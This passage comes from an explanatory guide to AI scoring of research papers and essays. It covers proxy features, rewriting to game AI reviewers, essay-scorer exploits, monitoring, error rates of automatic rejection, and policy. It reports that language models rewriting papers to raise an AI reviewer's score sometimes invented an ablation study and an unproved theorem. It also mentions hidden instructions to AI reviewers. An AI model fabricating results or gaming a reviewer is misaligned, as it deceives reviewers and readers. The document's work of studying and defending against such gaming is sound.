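Assisted papers were more complex on average in all three collections. Among unassisted papers, the more complex ones were more likely to have appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among assisted papers they were less likely to. Promotional language and syllables per word showed the same reversal. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the month and the field.

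Publication is a rough measure of quality, since a preprint posted in May 2024 had hardly any time to be published. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, using reviewers' scores, and found the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex language from a model often disguises weak research, but there is another possible explanation for their data. As they acknowledge, the detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, so the assisted group contains many who barely edited it. The papers in that group with the most complex language may be the least edited, and their authors may have been careless about the research too. The detector was also applied only to abstracts, and authors chose whether to use a model. Under either explanation, a scorer that rewards complexity will give higher scores to weaker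 papers within the assisted group.

That study compares two groups of papers from the same period, so it does not show a change over time. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compares submissions over time, using about 28,000 papers submitted to ICLR. It treats the 2024 conference as the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with acceptance.

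| Measure | 2017–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning fog index (higher is harder) | −0.03 | +0.16 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade (higher is harder) | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Words per sentence | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Vocabulary diversity | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Harder text went from a very slight disadvantage to a modest advantage, while long sentences became a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues summarise the new preference as "Professional but concise."

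This may not contradict the reversal among assisted papers, because Jung and colleagues did not separate assisted papers from unassisted ones, and the unassisted papers may outweigh the assisted ones in the newer data. That would not explain why complex writing had no advantage before 2023.

File formats may also have contributed, since accepted ICLR 2024 papers are public only as final versions. If the review copies of the rejected papers had numbered lines, text-extraction software could count each line number as a word and make those papers' sentences look longer. Even the largest correlation in the table accounts for less than 3% of the variation in decisions. A developer therefore can't assume even the direction of the relationship between complexity and acceptance, and has to measure it at the venue in question.

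### Whether assisted writing means weak work

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, give reasons not to replace a reward for polish with a penalty for signs of a language model. They analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics and used a trained classifier to label the newer ones as assisted or unassisted. Assisted articles cited more references, on a wider range of topics, and appeared in journals with higher impact factors on average. They did not receive fewer citations over a fixed period after publication.

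All of these articles had passed peer review, so the weakest assisted manuscripts may be missing. Feng and colleagues also caution that citations and impact factors are imperfect signs of scientific value. The reversal in preprints concerns how quality varies with complexity among assisted papers. It does not imply that assisted papers are worse on average, so it is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result.

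A scorer that penalized assisted writing would be using another proxy feature, and the penalty would also affect some groups of authors more than others. In the health informatics data, assisted articles more often had a first author based outside the English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that adopting a language model was associated with 89% more preprints on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

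### Rewriting a paper to suit the scorer

An author who wants a higher score can now have a whole paper rewritten for about 25 cents. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested this kind of rewriting on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. A language model reviewed each paper. A second model used the review to rewrite the text for a higher score, without any new experiments. The first model then rated the new version.

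The researchers tested 24 conditions, combining four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Ratings tended to rise more when the reviewer was from OpenAI's GPT family than when it was Claude. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so some of the increase may reflect a preference for related models' prose.

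The feedback probably matters. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran controlled style rewrites with a model that saw no review, no reviewer's average score rose by more than about 0.1 points. The two experiments used different papers and models, but the contrast suggests that a rewrite has to address what the reviewer asked for to raise the score much.

Baumann and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to style. On average, the rewriting added 52 hedging words to a paper and removed 29, and added 34 words of emphasis and removed 23. These are small changes for a full paper, and counting them does not show that they caused the higher ratings. The researchers also inspected five papers whose ratings had risen by at least a point. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained an invented ablation study, including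 its accuracy figures, and another a theorem without a proof.

An invented experiment is a more serious problem than a confident abstract, because a reviewer that reads only the paper cannot directly tell whether anyone ran the experiment.

Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice most conferences forbid. Openly using a model to improve the writing is generally allowed, but authors remain responsible for any false result it adds.

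### Whether the rewritten papers are better

Baumann and colleagues accept that language models can improve readability and grammar, and some might argue that clearer papers deserve higher scores. But they say these rewrites had no human oversight, targeted the AI reviewer's preferences, and left the underlying research unchanged.

That reply does not settle how much of the 0.45 points the papers deserved, because the reviewers gave a single overall rating and no human rated the rewritten versions. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, offers some evidence on both sides. A language model reviewed papers, and other models revised the low-scoring ones in response to its comments. The revisions improved both the human ratings and the model reviewer's ratings, which supports the reply.

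The same reviewer also preferred papers written by language models, although human judges did not. When it compared human-written ICLR papers with model-written papers on the same topics, it scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of comparisons and the human-written one higher in 26%. The model-written papers contained no real experiments, because the system that wrote them predicted its results instead of obtaining them. Yet the reviewer had passed an ordinary validation test, in which its scores for 100 other papers correlated with human scores at 0.50.

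A developer could measure how much of a score increase is deserved by having specialists rate the original and rewritten versions without knowing which is which. After dropping any rewrite that adds a false claim, the developer would compare the increase in the specialists' ratings with the increase in the scorer's, each in standard deviations of its own ratings. If the scorer's increase is much larger, the scorer is rewarding something that the specialists don't value.

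Once anyone can buy clarity for 25 cents, a paper's clarity is only weak evidence of how carefully the author ran the experiments, even if the writing has really become clearer. A clear paper can still deserve credit for being clear.

### Similar papers and similar reviews

Rewriting also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measured the similarity between papers. Average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, about one standard deviation. They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, so their significance test is hard to interpret. An increase is plausible, since the same few models rewrote every paper.

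AI reviews resemble each other too. For the same 60 papers, reviews of one paper by different AI reviewers had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. A larger comparison covered all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which the detection company Pangram had labelled as fully AI-generated. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. This difference is small, perhaps because real reviewers use a variety of models and prompts. Reviews with similar wording can also express different opinions.

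The ratings matter more for gaming. In the 60-paper sample, two AI reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.49, while two human reviewers' correlated at only 0.14. An AI reviewer's ratings correlated with a human's at 0.15, about the same as another human's did, but averaging many AI ratings helps much less than averaging many human ones. By these figures, the average rating of a very large AI panel would correlate with one further human's rating at 0.15/√0.49, or 0.21, compared with 0.14/√0.14, or 0.37, for a very large human panel.

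The sample is small and these estimates are rough, but they show the harm that shared errors can do. An author who finds a style that one AI reviewer overrates may get higher scores from the whole panel. Human reviewers also share biases, but their tastes vary more.

The researchers also compared reviewers' ratings with ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. A random accepted paper had a higher average human rating than a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for average AI ratings. This comparison favours the human ratings, because area chairs based their decisions partly on them and most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

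### The precedent in essay scoring

Developers of essay scorers have faced this problem for much longer. In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into a long, grammatical and meaningless essay. One essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a GRE practice site that used e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long.

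Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, confirmed the weakness on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 essays with Babel, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The generated essays' values for rare vocabulary did not overlap with those of real essays, but e-rater still gave them credit because a weighted sum does not check whether real students produce such values.

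The researchers then trained a detector on the same features. It separated generated from real essays without error in a test set of 41,260. Among 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged fewer than 100. Human raters had given all but one of those a score of 1 or judged them unscorable. In an important examination, ETS would send a flagged essay to a human reader.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since nobody can run the generator in an examination room. Students can still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. Cahill and colleagues agree that partly meaningless essays would be harder to detect, but they cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left between 80% and 90% of e-rater scores unchanged.

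Other ETS checks detect repeated words or sentences, text copied from the question, off-topic answers and unusual lengths. Repeating paragraphs fooled e-rater in a 2001 study, before developers had built up these defences. A length limit is a simpler remedy for padding. Perelman cites research on untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, in which length accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in grades.

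Memorised text from coached students is harder to detect, because it can be grammatical and roughly on topic. On one GRE task, e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools might be one reason, since human raters may mark down a memorised passage that e-rater scores highly.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the testing company Pearson responded to memorised essays with gaps where test takers insert the topic. Its detector measures how much of an answer matches known templates or the question itself. On 106 test answers, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few answers, the true rate of false alarms could still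 be as high as 6%.

After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily. Social media posts and recent answers showed that test takers had switched to new templates. Each later update raised the detection rate, which then fell again as word spread. But the advice online also improved, with more videos telling test takers that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to write about the question in correct English.

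### Monitoring a scorer in use

A falling detection rate can mean that people have stopped gaming a scorer or that they have found a better method. Samant and colleagues had to read recent answers and follow social media to tell which had happened. The same ambiguity applies to a model that scores papers, so each reviewing cycle needs a new random sample of papers with human ratings. The raters should not see the scorer's output. They should also not use a language model, because their ratings may then reflect the same proxies as the scorer's.

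The developer uses this sample to re-estimate how strongly each suspected proxy correlates with the ratings and with the scores. In case A, the warning level is a correlation of 0.28 between polish and quality. Detecting a fall from 0.50 to 0.28 with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 240 papers, assuming that the original correlation is known precisely and that each rating correlates with quality at 0.76, like those of the quality-only committees in the earlier example.

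The developer should also keep a fixed set of older papers with human ratings and run the scorer on it again each cycle. These papers don't change, so any change in their scores comes from the scorer, for instance because a company has updated the underlying model. The developer can also mix a few of the older papers into the new human sample, without identifying them, to check whether the raters' standards have changed.

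Raters can change their criteria in response to changes in how people write. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who no longer trust good prose as a sign of quality may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. A scorer retrained on those editors' decisions could learn to use reputation and institution as proxies in place of good prose.

| What to track each cycle | What a change may mean | Another possible cause |
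|---|---|---|
| A proxy's correlation with new human ratings | The proxy is gaining or losing value as evidence | Raters' standards have changed |
| The scorer's agreement with new human ratings | The scorer is becoming less accurate | The new papers are closer in quality |
| Scores on the fixed set of older papers | The scorer itself has changed | Random variation between runs |
| The average and spread of each proxy | Authors are adapting, or a tool has spread | The venue has changed its format or page limit |
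| Similarity between papers on the same subject | Styles are converging | More authors are working on the same problem |
| Papers with feature values outside the training range | Someone is exploiting the scorer | A new kind of research has appeared |

The last three rows need no human ratings, so the developer can check them as soon as submissions close. It is best to measure similarity among papers on the same subject, because a popular topic can make papers look alike even if their authors write differently. If papers on the same subject converge in style, the next sample sent for human rating should include more of the papers that changed most, with their ratings weighted so that the averages still represent the whole venue.

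## Deciding what the score may be used for

A scorer can be good enough for one use and harmful in another. If it wrongly tells an author that a paragraph is unclear, the author loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly rejects the paper and no human reads it, the author loses months and may never learn why.

| Use | Error that matters most | Who bears it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback to authors | Advice that raises the score without improving the paper | Authors and readers | Specialists prefer the revised papers without knowing which they are |
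| Checks of verifiable items | False alarms, and missed errors if reviewers stop looking | Reviewers and readers | Detection and false alarm rates on papers with planted errors |
| Flagging for extra review | Flags that favour papers with the right proxies | Reviewers, and authors whose papers get no flag | Comparison with extra reviews given at random |
| Second opinion | Reviewers adopt the scorer's bias | Authors whom the scorer underrates | Reviewers' ratings before and after they see the score |
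| Rejection without a human | A good paper rejected | The author | Error rates among rejected papers, overall and by group |

Rejecting a paper without human review needs the strongest evidence because no later step can catch a mistake. In the other uses, a person still decides, but this protects authors only if that person reads the paper.

### What automatic rejection would do to 10,000 papers

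PaperScorer's accuracy of 68% comes from a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Real conferences reject most submissions, so Konan and colleagues convert the model's output into a probability of acceptance at the venue's own rate:

p = σ(ℓ/τ + log(π/(1 − π)))

Here ℓ is the log-odds the model gives to "Accept", π is the venue's acceptance rate, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) as before. The constant τ reduces overconfidence, and they set it at 1.25 for the image model on ICLR papers. If the conference accepts 31.3% of papers, a 50% chance of acceptance in the balanced test corresponds to a 31% chance at the conference, and a 70% chance corresponds to 52%.

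A scorer is calibrated if the committee accepts about 20% of the papers that the scorer gives a 20% chance of acceptance, and likewise for every other percentage. PaperScorer does well by this standard. The correction for the acceptance rate reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates on ICLR papers from 12.7 percentage points to 2.3.

The model predicts "accept" when a paper's estimated probability of acceptance is above the venue's average of 31.3%, rather than above 50%, so its "accept" predictions can be right only 47% of the time even if it is well calibrated. Its "reject" predictions are right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for rejecting papers at random.

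These three percentages are enough to work out what would happen to 10,000 papers. If a is the share of "accept" calls, then 0.47a + 0.18(1 − a) = 0.313, so a is about 0.46.

| | Committee would accept | Committee would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer calls "accept" | 2,160 | 2,430 | 4,590 |
| PaperScorer calls "reject" | 970 | 4,440 | 5,410 |
| Total | 3,130 | 6,870 | 10,000 |

Rejecting every paper in the second row would save more than half of the reviewing, but it would also exclude 31% of the papers that the committee would have accepted (970 papers).

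The venue would save 5.6 sets of reviews for each of these papers it lost. An editor who would rather arrange 20 sets of reviews than lose one acceptable paper should let the program reject only papers with a probability below 5%. Far fewer papers would qualify. The calibration test is also too coarse for this threshold. It groups probabilities into bands ten percentage points wide, so it could fail to distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 8% among the papers given 5%.

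Some of the 970 papers are borderline, and a different committee might have rejected them anyway. But human committees make partly independent mistakes, so a paper rejected by one may be accepted by another. If the decisions were fully independent, a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at each of three venues would have a 12.5% chance of being rejected by all three. If all three venues use the same scorer to reject papers, a paper rejected at one will be rejected at the others unless the author changes it.

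The errors would also fall unevenly. Suppose the case B scorer from the running example, trained on reviewers who are slightly swayed by polish, rejects the same 54% of the majority's papers. It then rejects 75% of the papers from the less polished group, whose work is equally good. A paper of quality 1 has a 17% chance of automatic rejection if it comes from the majority and a 46% chance if it comes from the less polished group.

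### Why calibration does not reach quality

If PaperScorer gives 100 papers a 60% chance of acceptance and the committee accepts 60 of them, those predictions are perfectly calibrated whatever the committee's reasons were, even if it picked the papers with the best figures. A program that gave every paper a 31.3% chance, the overall acceptance rate, would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling papers apart.

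Calibration across the whole pool can also hide errors within a group. When the case B scorer gives the same score to a paper from the majority and a paper from the less polished group, reviewers rate the second paper 0.23 higher on average, because the scorer penalises rough writing more than they do. An owner who checks calibration separately for the group will find that gap. But the average difference in actual quality is 0.42, and the owner can't detect the remaining 0.19 by comparing scores with reviewers' ratings.

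Konan and colleagues checked PaperScorer's probabilities against later citations rather than reviewers' opinions. For 678 ICLR papers from 2025, the correlation was about 0.25, compared with 0.26 for human review scores. This is mildly encouraging, but acceptance itself brings a paper readers, so some of the correlation may come from predicting the decision rather than recognising useful work. Konan and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and say that PaperScorer is "not a replacement for peer review".

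### Whether current models judge substance at all

A language model reviewer doesn't learn from one venue's decisions, so in principle it could judge the research itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, experienced researchers scored them, and the study checked whether other models preferred the same proposals.

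Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that researchers called strong. The benchmark keeps only strong preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which leaves 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

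The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tasks. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues find some evidence that models given two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Directness would then be a proxy for quality, since a proposal can answer a question directly and still be a poor use of a year.

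These scores should be interpreted with caution. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. With more effort, the researchers and the model might both answer differently. Judging a proposal is also a different task from judging a finished paper, which contains results.

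Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested reviewing more directly in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They altered papers so that the results, interpretation and claims were no longer consistent with each other, then compared reviews of the sound and faulty versions. The faults had no significant effect on the reviews. The systems they tested are older than today's best models, so the experiment needs repeating. An owner can run it on any scorer alongside the counterfactual tests of style, though unlike in those tests, a good scorer's output should change.

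Scores can also be too generous to tell weak papers from strong ones. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had nine openly available models rate papers from OpenReview. The models' average ratings ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and their reported confidence was high whether or not they were right. Their ratings were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or below, but by 1 point or less on papers that humans had rated 7 or above.

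Akella and colleagues describe the second result as reasonable accuracy on strong papers, but it's weak evidence of any ability to recognise good work, because a program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern.

They nevertheless see a role for such models in screening before review, because the models' ratings correlated better with later citations and measures of novelty than with reviewers' scores. But a paper with five years of citations was public long before these models existed, so the models may have learned from their training text which papers became famous. Repeating the test on new papers and counting their citations later would settle this. The models also give most weak papers a high rating, so they would screen out few of them.

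### Uses that leave the decision to people

In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue for supervised AI help. They say it should be compared with peer review as it is, not with an ideal version of it. They cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16 per cent found none. Later training programmes improved this only slightly, and the benefit did not last.

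**Checks of verifiable items** have the strongest case for use. One such check, GRIM, tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, their total is a whole number, so the average can be 97/28 = 3.46 or 98/28 = 3.50, but not 3.48. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, about half of the psychology articles checked with GRIM contained impossible averages. Such a check can't learn a proxy because it isn't fitted to anyone's judgment, and an editor can confirm each result with a calculator. It can't distinguish a typing error from a fabricated result, so someone still has to ask the authors.

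Language models can also check for errors that are harder to define, but less reliably. In a small early test, GPT-4 found the planted mistake in 7 of 13 short computer science papers. The model's report should give the line and the mistake, because a reviewer can't check a lower score that has no explanation.

**Feedback** is also fairly safe, since the person who receives it can ignore it. ICLR ran a randomised experiment in which a language model commented on reviewers' drafts. Konan and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that raters who did not know which reviews had received comments judged the revised ones better. In another study, 57% of researchers found GPT-4's reviews of papers helpful, but authors can be pleased with advice that only makes a paper sound better. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting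 experiments show the danger, since a model that revised papers to get better reviews from an AI sometimes invented results.

**Flagging for extra review** can create a lot of work. If an editor ordered another review for every paper that the committee rejects and PaperScorer labels "accept", the pool above would need 2,430 extra reviews, so the editor would need a higher cutoff. The flags would also give a second chance only to papers with high scores, which in the running example are disproportionately the polished ones. Using some of the extra reviews on randomly chosen rejected papers would give other papers a chance and show whether the flags find more of the committee's mistakes than choosing at random does.

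**A second opinion** can make decisions both more accurate and less fair. The case B reviewers' ratings also contain random error with a variance of 0.60. Suppose their average rating moves halfway towards the score once they have seen it.

| | Before seeing the score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings and quality | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Weight on polish divided by weight on quality | 0.25 | 0.55 |
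| Share of the less polished group accepted (25% for the majority) | 20% | 15% |
| Correlation between ratings and the score | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Seeing the score makes the reviewers' ratings more accurate, because the scorer doesn't share their random errors. It also leads them to give too much weight to polish, as the scorer does, which disadvantages the group. In the last row, the scorer seems to have improved greatly, although only the reviewers have changed. An owner who measures agreement after introducing the scorer will mistake its influence for accuracy. Reviewers should therefore submit a rating before they see the score, and the owner should keep both that rating and the one they give afterward.

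Konan and colleagues obtained a similar gain when they gave PaperScorer's probability for each paper to Claude Code, a coding agent acting as a reviewer. The agent's accuracy in predicting decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, mainly because it wrongly accepted fewer papers. They warn that explanations written after the fact can be invented. PaperScorer gives no reasons, so any reasons in the review are the agent's own attempt to justify the number, and an author who addresses them may not fix what lowered the score.

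In a pilot at its 2026 conference, AAAI added AI-generated reviews to the human ones, but the AI reviews gave no ratings or recommendations. This prevents an AI score from influencing reviewers, though a confidently written paragraph can sway them too.

The two sides of this debate are closer than they seem. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the evidence for AI assistance low-certainty and ask for limited pilots, while Akella and colleagues object mainly to models that review without supervision. In practice, they differ over how much supervision a busy editor will provide. An editor who has an hour to confirm 500 suggested rejections can spend about seven seconds on each, so the venue is in effect rejecting papers automatically, regardless of its official policy.

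### What European law requires of essay scorers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes any AI system intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, universities or vocational training as high-risk. This includes automated exam marking. The supplier must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The institution using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and tell students that the system is in use.

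The Act as adopted applies these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so institutions need to check the current text to see which date applies. A conference that scores research papers is not evaluating learning outcomes. But a university that uses those scores to choose between candidates could fall under the Act's separate high-risk category for hiring and promotion.

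### What a scorer's owner should publish

- **Permitted uses.** List what the score may decide, what it may not, and who can overrule it.
- **The target and the labels.** Define the quality that the score should measure, and include the record of known and untested label biases.
- **Errors at the real acceptance rate.** Give a table of counts like the one for 10,000 papers, both overall and for each group of authors that the owner can identify lawfully.
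- **Calibration on the latest year.** Use narrow bands near any cutoff. Konan and colleagues found that models trained on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026, so an old calibration curve is not enough.
- **Baseline and counterfactual results.** Report how well superficial features alone predict the label, and how far the score moves when an editor changes one proxy or breaks the paper's reasoning. Include margins of error.
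- **Variation between runs.** Konan and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro twice on 199 papers and got a different decision for about 11% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 2% of 208 papers.
- **Versions and dates.** Name the underlying model, the prompt and the last year of training data, and announce every change.
- **Overrides and appeals.** State how often people depart from the score, how long they spend on each case, and how many appeals succeed.
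- **A random audit of rejections.** If the scorer rejects papers by itself, nobody learns which of them were good. The owner should send a random sample to full review without telling the reviewers why. Estimating an error rate of 18% to within 3 points takes about 630 papers.
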